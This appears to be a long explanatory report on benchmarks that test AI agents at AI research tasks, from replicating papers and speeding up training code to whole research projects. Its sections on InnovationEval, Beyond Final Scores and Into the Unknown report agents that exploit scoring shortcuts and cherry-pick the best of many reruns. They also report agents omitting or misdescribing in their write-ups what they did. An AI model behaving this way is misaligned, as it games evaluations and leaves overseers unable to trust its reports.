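| Main comparison (weight 3) | The code for both methods is correct | 1 | Pass |
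| | The comparison ran | 1 | Pass |
| | The new method wins by about the reported margin | 2 | Fail |
| Second experiment (weight 1) | The code is correct | 1 | Pass |
| | The experiment ran | 1 | Fail |
| | The result matches the paper | 2 | Fail |

The main comparison scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the second experiment scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. The whole attempt scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 4, or about 44%, even though the agent hasn't reproduced any findings. OpenAI gave partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. A score of 44% therefore doesn't mean that an agent replicated 44% of the papers, or even 44% of their results.

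The same attempt would score 100% on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the leaves about code, without running anything. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test in the same harness, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of Code-Dev because the full test takes so much time and computing power. A cited PaperBench score could come from either version, so it helps to check which one was used.

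### A language model as the judge

Grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours, so OpenAI used a language model as the judge. The model grades each leaf of the rubric separately. It receives the paper, the rubric, the leaf's requirement and the submitted files that seem most relevant, then passes or fails the leaf.

Starace and colleagues tested the AI judge by grading replication attempts for five papers by hand and comparing its verdicts with theirs. They chose OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, which agreed with the human graders on 83% of rubric leaves and cost about $66 per attempt. Its F1 score was also 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that were deserved, with recall, the share of deserved passes that it gave. The larger o1 had an F1 score of 0.84 but cost $830 per attempt.

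An accuracy of 83% means that about one verdict in six was wrong. Each paper has hundreds of leaves, so many of these mistakes will cancel out if they go in both directions, but not if the judge consistently passes work that should fail, such as code that looks right but has a subtle bug. The researchers had not yet tested the judge against submissions designed to fool it and suggested this as future work.

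### Agents and PhDs

In the first results, from April 2025, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the four other models all scored below 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, either treating the task as finished or having hit a problem they could not solve. Their experiments also tended to be small. The submitted scripts ran for five and a half minutes on average, although OpenAI allowed 12 hours for each.

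The harness again made a large difference. When the researchers removed the option to stop early and prompted the models to work step by step, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, which moved o1 ahead of Claude. The researchers suspected that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models.

For a human comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They worked part-time on four of the papers and could use AI assistants. Three people attempted each paper, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with complete data, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first but barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours, a pattern similar to the one RE-Bench had found.

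The human score of 41.4% is the best of three attempts, chosen partway through, so a typical PhD would probably have scored lower. Even so, skilled people with two full days of working time completed less than half of the weighted requirements, so an agent could outperform them without fully replicating any paper.

These scores all come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are now a poor guide to what agents can do. Those models most often failed by giving up early, whereas the agents in the 2026 harness study worked productively for hours on Kaggle problems. Newer agents would therefore probably score much higher on PaperBench, though this doesn't show how much higher. New scores would also need to be checked for memorization, because the original code for almost all 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent to have affected the models they tested,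 but warned that later models could be affected.

### How OpenAI has used the two tests

OpenAI's researchers proposed both tests as measures of model autonomy for the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. They suggested that Anthropic and Google DeepMind could use them in the same way. OpenAI used MLE-bench in GPT-5's system card (OpenAI's version of a model card), but with 30 competitions instead of 75, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues. At 24 chip-hours per competition, this reduces a run from 1,800 chip-hours to 720. The smaller set is also harder, because only 5 of its 30 competitions are in the easiest group, compared with 22 of the 75. Scores on the two sets therefore don't belong on the same trend line.

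OpenAI has retired at least one related test, the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company recommended replacing it because it had become increasingly contaminated. MLE-bench and PaperBench also rely on public material and could have the same problem. Neither that decision nor OpenAI's use of MLE-bench and PaperBench around the time of GPT-5 shows whether it has kept them for later models.

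### Choosing the question and working in existing code

In MLE-bench, the agent is given a goal and looks for a method that achieves it. In PaperBench, the agent is also given the method, and the hard part is understanding a technical description, filling in missing details and organizing many experiments in limited time. Agents that do well on both can handle a good part of what Epoch AI's task list calls Build and Run. Neither benchmark requires them to decide which problem is worth working on or when to abandon an idea.

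Replication is also easier than new research in one respect, because the published paper reports what the result should be. If an agent's numbers come out very different, it probably has a bug and can look for it. A researcher with a new idea has no such result to compare against, so an agent's failed experiment is hard to interpret, as one of Owen's interviewees pointed out. An agent could be good at writing and running experiments and still leave the researcher to work out what a failure means.

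The other large gap is that agents in both tests write their own programs from scratch instead of working with existing code. PaperBench bans the papers' original code to ensure this. MLE-bench grades only a file of predictions, so a messy program that works once scores as well as a clean one. An engineer at a frontier lab usually has to change a large private codebase without breaking other people's experiments, which takes inside knowledge that METR's outside contractors lacked. Lab code also has to run across many chips at once, while agents in the original versions of both tests normally had one. After an agent reproduces a paper's result, someone still has to fit the method into the lab's training system and find out whether it works in a much larger model.

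## Tests of making model training faster or better

In several newer tests, agents try to make training code faster or find methods that reach the same model quality with less training. Unlike Kaggle medals, such results are directly useful to a frontier lab. In one of these tests, the speed-up achieved by Anthropic's models rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in less than a year.

### Anthropic's training task

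Anthropic runs the same test on each new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. The task is much like RE-Bench's Optimize LLM Foundry. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

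The person doubles the training speed twice in a working day, and Mythos Preview doubles it nearly six times. The human figure covers at most one day's work, and Anthropic gives no estimate of the speedup a person could achieve in a month.

The 52-fold figure also depends on how slow the original code was. For example, if a script takes 520 seconds and an agent cuts that to 10, the speed-up is 52-fold. If an engineer had already cut the time to 20 seconds, the same final program would count as a 2-fold speed-up. Anthropic makes this point and warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. It considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative than the 52-fold figure.

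The result doesn't imply that a lab works 52 times faster, mainly because engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code for Anthropic's real training runs. If those runs became 52 times faster, it would be as if the company had 52 times as many chips.

The figure also measures a program's running time rather than a researcher's working time. To calculate a task speed-up, we would need to know how long Claude and a person each take to reach the same result. Amdahl's law would also limit the overall benefit. If this kind of optimization took up a tenth of a lab's working hours, finishing it instantly would make the lab's work as a whole only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, times faster. The 52-fold result comes from the same system card in which Anthropic said that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress.

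### The other tasks in the suite

The training task belongs to a set that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous levels of research ability. For each task, the company estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a certain result. A model that did not reach these results was unlikely to be able to automate research. The table shows the main tasks from the Mythos Preview system card. The kernel scores come from *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation, usually on a graphics chip.

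| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code (average) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× in 4 to 8 hours |
| Speed up a kernel (best result) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× in 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot (highest score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 in 4 hours |
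| Build a novel compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% in 40 hours |

Mythos Preview passed every mark except the one for the compiler. The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the five tasks, so small differences between models probably mean little.

Anthropic called the suite saturated and said it had expected this of a model at that level. It had already stopped reporting tasks with a maximum score because they no longer distinguished between recent models. The speed-up tasks have no maximum, so they can still rank models, but scores far above the highest human reference point cannot be converted into hours of expert work. In September 2026, Anthropic did not run these tests for Claude Mythos 5.1. It said they were no longer a significant factor in its decisions about safety thresholds, which it now based mainly on staff experience using the model and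 internal measures of the pace of progress.

In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported a test in which the model had less than a day and a single H100 to work on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public problem.

### Starting from well-optimized code

The nanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy. In the main track, participants compete to reach that level fastest on eight H100 GPUs. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

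An agent given the latest record has to improve code that specialists have worked on for almost two years, which is closer to the situation at a lab. METR (2026) ran this test in July with six agents, spending roughly $10,000 on each, including chips. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor, to make training 1% faster. METR then worked out each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget below which the agent would make more progress than people and above which it would make less.

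The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At $2,500 per percentage point, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it measured their final programs again. Training times vary a little from run to run, and the agents had counted lucky runs as improvements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though METR called them modest.

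The human cost is very uncertain, and METR's harness was probably inefficient, since experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the spending in most runs. METR doubts that a better harness would change the horizons dramatically or allow much larger gains. The tests also used different models and hardware, but those differences don't easily explain such a large contrast with Anthropic's result. Agents can make code that has had little optimization many times faster and still struggle to gain a few percent on code that experts have already optimized.

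### The optimizer contest of August 2026

Another track of the speedrun measures training in steps instead of seconds. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and then a rule called the optimizer adjusts the model's numbers. Contestants may change the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments. They may not change the data or the model's design.

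Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for autonomous research, ran 18 models on this track. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, each with eight H200 chips and no internet access. Agents started with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps, though the organizers had not yet accepted that submission. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the model eight times and beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand tries.

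The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut training from 3,290 steps to 2,726, a 17% reduction. The human record is 2,600 steps, a 21% reduction, so Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the record. That is a useful saving, but even matching the record would have made training only about 1.27 times faster, and less than that if the new optimizer took longer per step.

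The table has selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
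| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 leads partly because it ran longer. After 24 hours it was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model at that point. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so these are best results rather than typical ones. Still, Fable 5 kept finding improvements for more than a week, which 2024 agents could not do on RE-Bench.

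The changes that worked all refined the optimizer and its settings. Agents rescaled the updates to the model, set upper and lower limits on the size of those updates and of the model's numbers, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged several versions of the model near the end of training. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run.

Most models found much the same familiar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger agents repeated experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

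Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents could read other contestants' work. After two weeks and about 10,000 training runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 training steps, beating the human record of 2,990 at the time. Its best recipe relied heavily on methods that people had just published. In one phase, the agents could pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check, and they failed to improve on the baseline. By August, the human record was 390 steps lower.

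Agents have nonetheless improved quickly on this kind of work. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al.) found that agents struggled to reproduce known nanoGPT improvements even with detailed hints. Scores also depend on the version of the problem. In NanoGPT-Bench, another test that Prime Intellect cites, agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of the progress humans made in five months.

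### Training a better model

While the speedrun tests whether agents can reach a fixed model quality with less training, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much they can improve a model with fixed resources. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Agents received a small untuned model, one benchmark to improve and ten hours on a single H100. They could search the web, collect data and choose any training method, but could not train on the test questions or substitute another model. Four small models and seven benchmarks, in subjects from mathematics to health advice, made 28 combinations.

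In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short Python functions. It started with about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours with 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the test from running. With 48 minutes left, it started a final round of training on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3%.

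The reference scores come from the official versions of the models, which their developers post-trained. These averaged 51.1%, while the models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% and the untuned models 7.5%. The untuned models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' apparent gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format.

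Developers have a large advantage in this comparison because they use thousands of chip-hours for post-training. But they need a model that is good at many things, while the agent can concentrate on one benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89% on a test of function calling, which means producing correctly formatted requests to other software. Google's own version scored 67%, though the agent's version was not a better assistant overall.

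Scores have risen since then. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, GPT-5.6 Sol trained Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, to an average score of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version and 4.5% for the untuned one. This closed 79% of the gap, though the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier average across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one at function calling, by 93.5% to 84%, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, compared with 49.2%. A program can check a function call exactly, while another model judges the writing.

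Some of the progress comes from harnesses. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that improved results by giving agents set procedures for planning, finding data and tracking experiments.

AIRS-Bench compares agents with published research. It has 20 tasks from recent papers, in areas such as language modeling, bioinformatics and forecasting. An agent gets the problem, the data and 24 hours on one H200, but no starting code, and cannot see its score on the final test. The worst result that any agent produced counts as 0, and the best published result counts as 1. In between, the scale is logarithmic. If "error" means the distance from a perfect result, then

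score = log(worst error / agent's error) / log(worst error / published error)

Suppose the worst agent gets 50% of answers wrong, the best published method 5%, and a new agent 10%. The new agent scores log 5 / log 10, or 0.70, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the published method.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) reported average scores in this range. Their standard agent, built on a fairly small open-weight model, scored 0.684. When they had the agent propose 15 changes at each step and used a language model to choose which one to run, the score rose to 0.711, or to 0.729 if the language model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. The improved agents matched the standard agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours, and together they beat the best published result on two tasks.

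Compute for experiments is scarce at labs, so choosing experiments better could matter as much as writing code faster. But the possible gain on AIRS-Bench was limited, because the agent could choose only among changes the model proposed. An agent that always picked the proposal with the best final test score, which it could not do in practice, would have reached only 0.759.

### Shallow and deep improvements

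One objection to all these tests is that they give the agent a number and reward it for adjusting things until the number improves. The nanoGPT records help show how serious this objection is, because people worked on the same problem and could use any kind of idea. METR sorted the 77 records by how far each idea went beyond routine work.

| Depth | Kind of idea | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Adopting a library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
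| Moderate | Adapting a technique in a way that takes expertise | Changing the amount of text per step in three phases |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of one from another area | Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model extra information about pairs of neighboring word pieces |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Speed-ups multiply, so deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of 31 / 21, or about 1.5. By the contest's own measure, most of the progress came from work that agents can increasingly do. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a similar pattern in a human contest to train small models, where some of the strongest results came from carefully tuning existing components. Tuning is a large part of real AI development, so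 a test that rewards it measures a skill labs need.

But a contest does not measure how useful an idea is elsewhere. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library, made nanoGPT training 30% faster, but a lab whose code was already efficient would gain nothing from it. Muon, which evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it, gave a somewhat smaller gain, cutting the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers went on to use it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations that help more as models grow. Results from one small model don't show whether an innovation is one of these or works only at that size.

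By April 2026, AI agents shared credit with a person for four of the improvements in the record history. METR rated all four as shallow to moderate. One of the agents, Station, also discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. Recent human records are not much deeper on average, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. The August runs are stronger evidence, since 18 models searched for days without producing a new method, but Prime Intellect could not tell whether this reflected a limit of the models or of the contest.

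If agents are mostly limited to shallow improvements, running more of them will bring diminishing returns. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit within its reach, so a second run of the same agent finds little left. People work more slowly but can reach higher. In that case, a lab would get a burst of improvements from each new model, then slower progress until a stronger model arrived or a researcher's new idea gave the agents something else to tune.

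Anthropic's early experience with Mythos Preview was consistent with this. Staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up on these claims, it found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in nature. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

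## Tests of whole research projects

In an optimization contest, an agent has a number to improve, but most research starts with a question, and the researcher has to decide what to try, what evidence would settle the question and when to drop an approach. Such work is difficult to grade because it has no answer key. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, and in 2025 one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But reviewers are inconsistent, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

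Kirgis and colleagues devised an alternative called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have memorized the answer and cannot find it online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

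The Personas paper, co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about personas, or stable patterns of behavior in language models. The agent had to find out whether researchers could break a persona down into traits, measure those traits, and control them by changing the numbers inside the model.

The TabPFN paper, led from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables, such as clinical or financial records. The models' accuracy can drop without warning when new records differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect such a drop without access to the right answers for the new records, and ignore harmless changes in the data.

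Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for renting chips. The agents could search the web, pass work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The organizers stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable final draft.

The agents did the engineering themselves, surveying the literature, running hundreds of experiments and producing formatted papers. When four rented machines kept crashing during the TabPFN run, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The engineering went better than predicted, since nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

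The authors nonetheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent proposed another alarm, but it closely resembled published methods. It was also much weaker on real changes in data than on artificial ones, scoring 0.60 rather than 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

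The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, including formal and cheerful, without a principled reason. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the measure could rise without any deeper change in the persona. The review credited one unexpected finding, that a model could pick up the style associated with a known kind of misbehavior without misbehaving.

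The reviewers found both agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when early experiments gave disappointing results. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small tests, and never changed direction again, although more than four days remained. The Personas agent had planned about 40 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

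### How far two cases go

Two papers are too few to give a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These are real sources of bias, but they are unlikely to explain the main faults. Drawing a general conclusion from a handful of failed attempts is a mistake whether a human or an AI does it, and both papers exceeded the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

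The comparison with the original papers is also unequal, since their authors had much longer and used far more chip time. The organizers doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers mostly objected to the agents' choices. But a better harness might keep an agent from stopping early. To check this, the organizers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It did find a real data set with the right kind of change, but again contributed nothing new.

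*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of a similar kind, mostly in the natural sciences. It had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 papers, in directions scientists had suggested. None of the 135 results met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with its own records. The standard was strict, since a result failed if it missed a single item. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and passed the integrity check more often than any other, on 11 of its 15 papers, so the ranking of agents is less reliable than the overall result. Physics and chemistry papers are also only indirect evidence about AI development.

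### A hidden method as the yardstick

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also lets agents search freely for ideas, but it grades the results with a score instead of reviewers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how two agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

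When a lab trains a model by reinforcing its successful attempts, a long attempt earns only a single verdict, right or wrong, which gives little indication of where it went wrong. SDPO gets more out of each attempt:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution.
3. With the feedback added to its prompt, the same model goes back over its answer and calculates, at each word, how likely each possible next word now is.
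4. Training moves the model's original probabilities, those without the feedback, toward the new ones.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), a paper that builds on SDPO, gives the quantity that training tries to reduce. In words, it is

loss = sum over all positions of KL(next word given question ‖ next word given question and feedback)

Both sides also depend on the answer up to that point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Training holds the right-hand side fixed, so only the model without the feedback changes.

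Suppose a model writes a program to average a list of numbers and divides by the wrong total. After reading the failed test, it assigns a low probability to the wrong divisor but still assigns high probabilities to the surrounding lines, so most of the correction falls on the mistake. SDPO works best with models that are already good at using feedback, because the model acts as its own teacher. On weaker models, it can do worse than GRPO, the established method SDPO's inventors used for comparison.

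Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, equal to one GPU running for 125 days. The agents had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch normalized the scores much as RE-Bench does, with the existing method at 0% and SDPO at 100%.

On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But it also made training much slower, and a lab could have used the extra time to train longer with another method. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar amounts of time. They also excluded improvements that came from outside the task's rules. Together, these corrections lowered the figure to 15%, which doesn't show how much of the drop came from slow training alone. Someone who cared only about the quality of the final model might give less weight to the time correction. Even then, the improvement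 seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not use it. If Epoch AI tested the limited version, the result may understate what Anthropic's own staff can get from the model.

SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is a published success, and the comparison leaves out the many human ideas that failed. Nobody gave ordinary researchers the same task and budget, so the test cannot show whether the agents did worse than a typical researcher would have.

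Agents' results can look very different depending on the comparison. They fell far short of a method good enough to be the subject of a paper, but did far better than two people who had about a week. The second comparison comes from a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while the two human researchers had recovered 23%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 in computing power. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

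New ideas are rare in other tests too. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that agents produced for AI optimization tasks, each the best of three attempts by one model at one task. Only three used a novel approach, while 16 exploited shortcuts in the task's scoring.

### Inflated results

Both agents in InnovationEval made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

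Rerunning a method and reporting only its best score can make a useless method look like an improvement. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The agents also described their new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or were largely borrowed. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating, but the agents' records show that both agents had recognized the effect of the reruns. People therefore had to check each result.

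The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better. The organizers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. One possible reason is that these agents had no score to beat and could still write a paper about a negative result. *Into the Unknown* weakens that explanation, because about half of its questions also had no single measure to optimize, yet most of the agents' papers failed the integrity check.

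### When the models already knew the method

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test now measured whether they could implement the method rather than invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

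Getting experiments to run is easier than getting a method to deliver its full benefit, so this result may not conflict with the shadow evaluations, where agents did the engineering well. SDPO was known to work, so a good researcher would usually have looked for a bug before giving up on it. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO much as the TabPFN agent rejected an approach after one small test. In both cases the code ran, but the agent may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the result.

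### Choosing the next step

Whole projects depend on many small decisions, and Anthropic has tested these separately. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it recovered. Anthropic gave several Claude models the record up to each moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

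The selection heavily favors the models because it includes only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

The two results allow a rough estimate of how the models would do in ordinary work. If a share *q* of all decisions are detours, the model makes the better choice in about

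0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of them. This reaches one half only when *q* is about 68%. Researchers would have to go astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions before the model's choices were better than theirs most of the time.

The 20% result suggests that the judge was not simply favoring suggestions from another Claude model. But nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. There were only 129 of them, though, so each figure could be off by about eight points.

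Models have also done worse than experts on larger decisions. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellows program, tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers and 50% for random guessing.

### Automating research and assisting it

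Agents that fail these tests may still help researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol fell far short of SDPO and failed the repeated TabPFN project, yet OpenAI said on a livestream launching the model that Sol had helped post-train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card omits this claim. But the claim is compatible with both failures, because a researcher who already has a plan can use an agent that could not have come up with that plan.

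An agent can speed up a researcher even if it usually fails to complete a whole project alone. Suppose a project has ten equally long steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Working alone, it completes the project correctly in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of attempts. If a researcher instead checks every step and redoes the failed ones, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the step, the researcher spends 0.2 of the original time checking and 0.1 redoing steps, and so works 3.3 times faster. An agent that gets each step right only half the time would complete about one project in a thousand alone, but the researcher would still work 1 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 1.4, times faster.

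The speed-up depends heavily on how long checking takes. With the 90% agent, if checking took 60% as long as doing the work, the speed-up would fall from 3.3 to 1.4. If it took 90% as long, there would be no gain. Inflated write-ups force people to check more, so they are a problem for assistance as well as for automation. The shadow-evaluation agents made checking easier by supplying a script that reproduced all their results.

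The steps in a real project differ, and an agent may help a lot with code but hardly at all with deciding what a result means. How much this limits a lab depends on how often it needs that judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team about the shadow evaluations, expects rapid progress on goals that are easy to verify, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress overall, because the remaining work would limit the speed. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. On that view, a few people could choose the directions for many agents.

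Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. But the agents in their study failed because they used unsuitable data, trusted small experiments and kept going despite evidence against their approach, not because they lacked a breakthrough. Incremental work requires the same judgment about data, tests and when to stop.

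## Why high scores became hard to interpret

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and the speedrun tests use different scales, so their scores can't be combined directly. METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on a common scale, the time each would take a skilled person. An agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The measure became one of the best-known indicators of AI progress. By mid-2026, however, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models well, and one model's estimate depended mainly on how METR counted cheating.

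### Timing people, then fitting a curve

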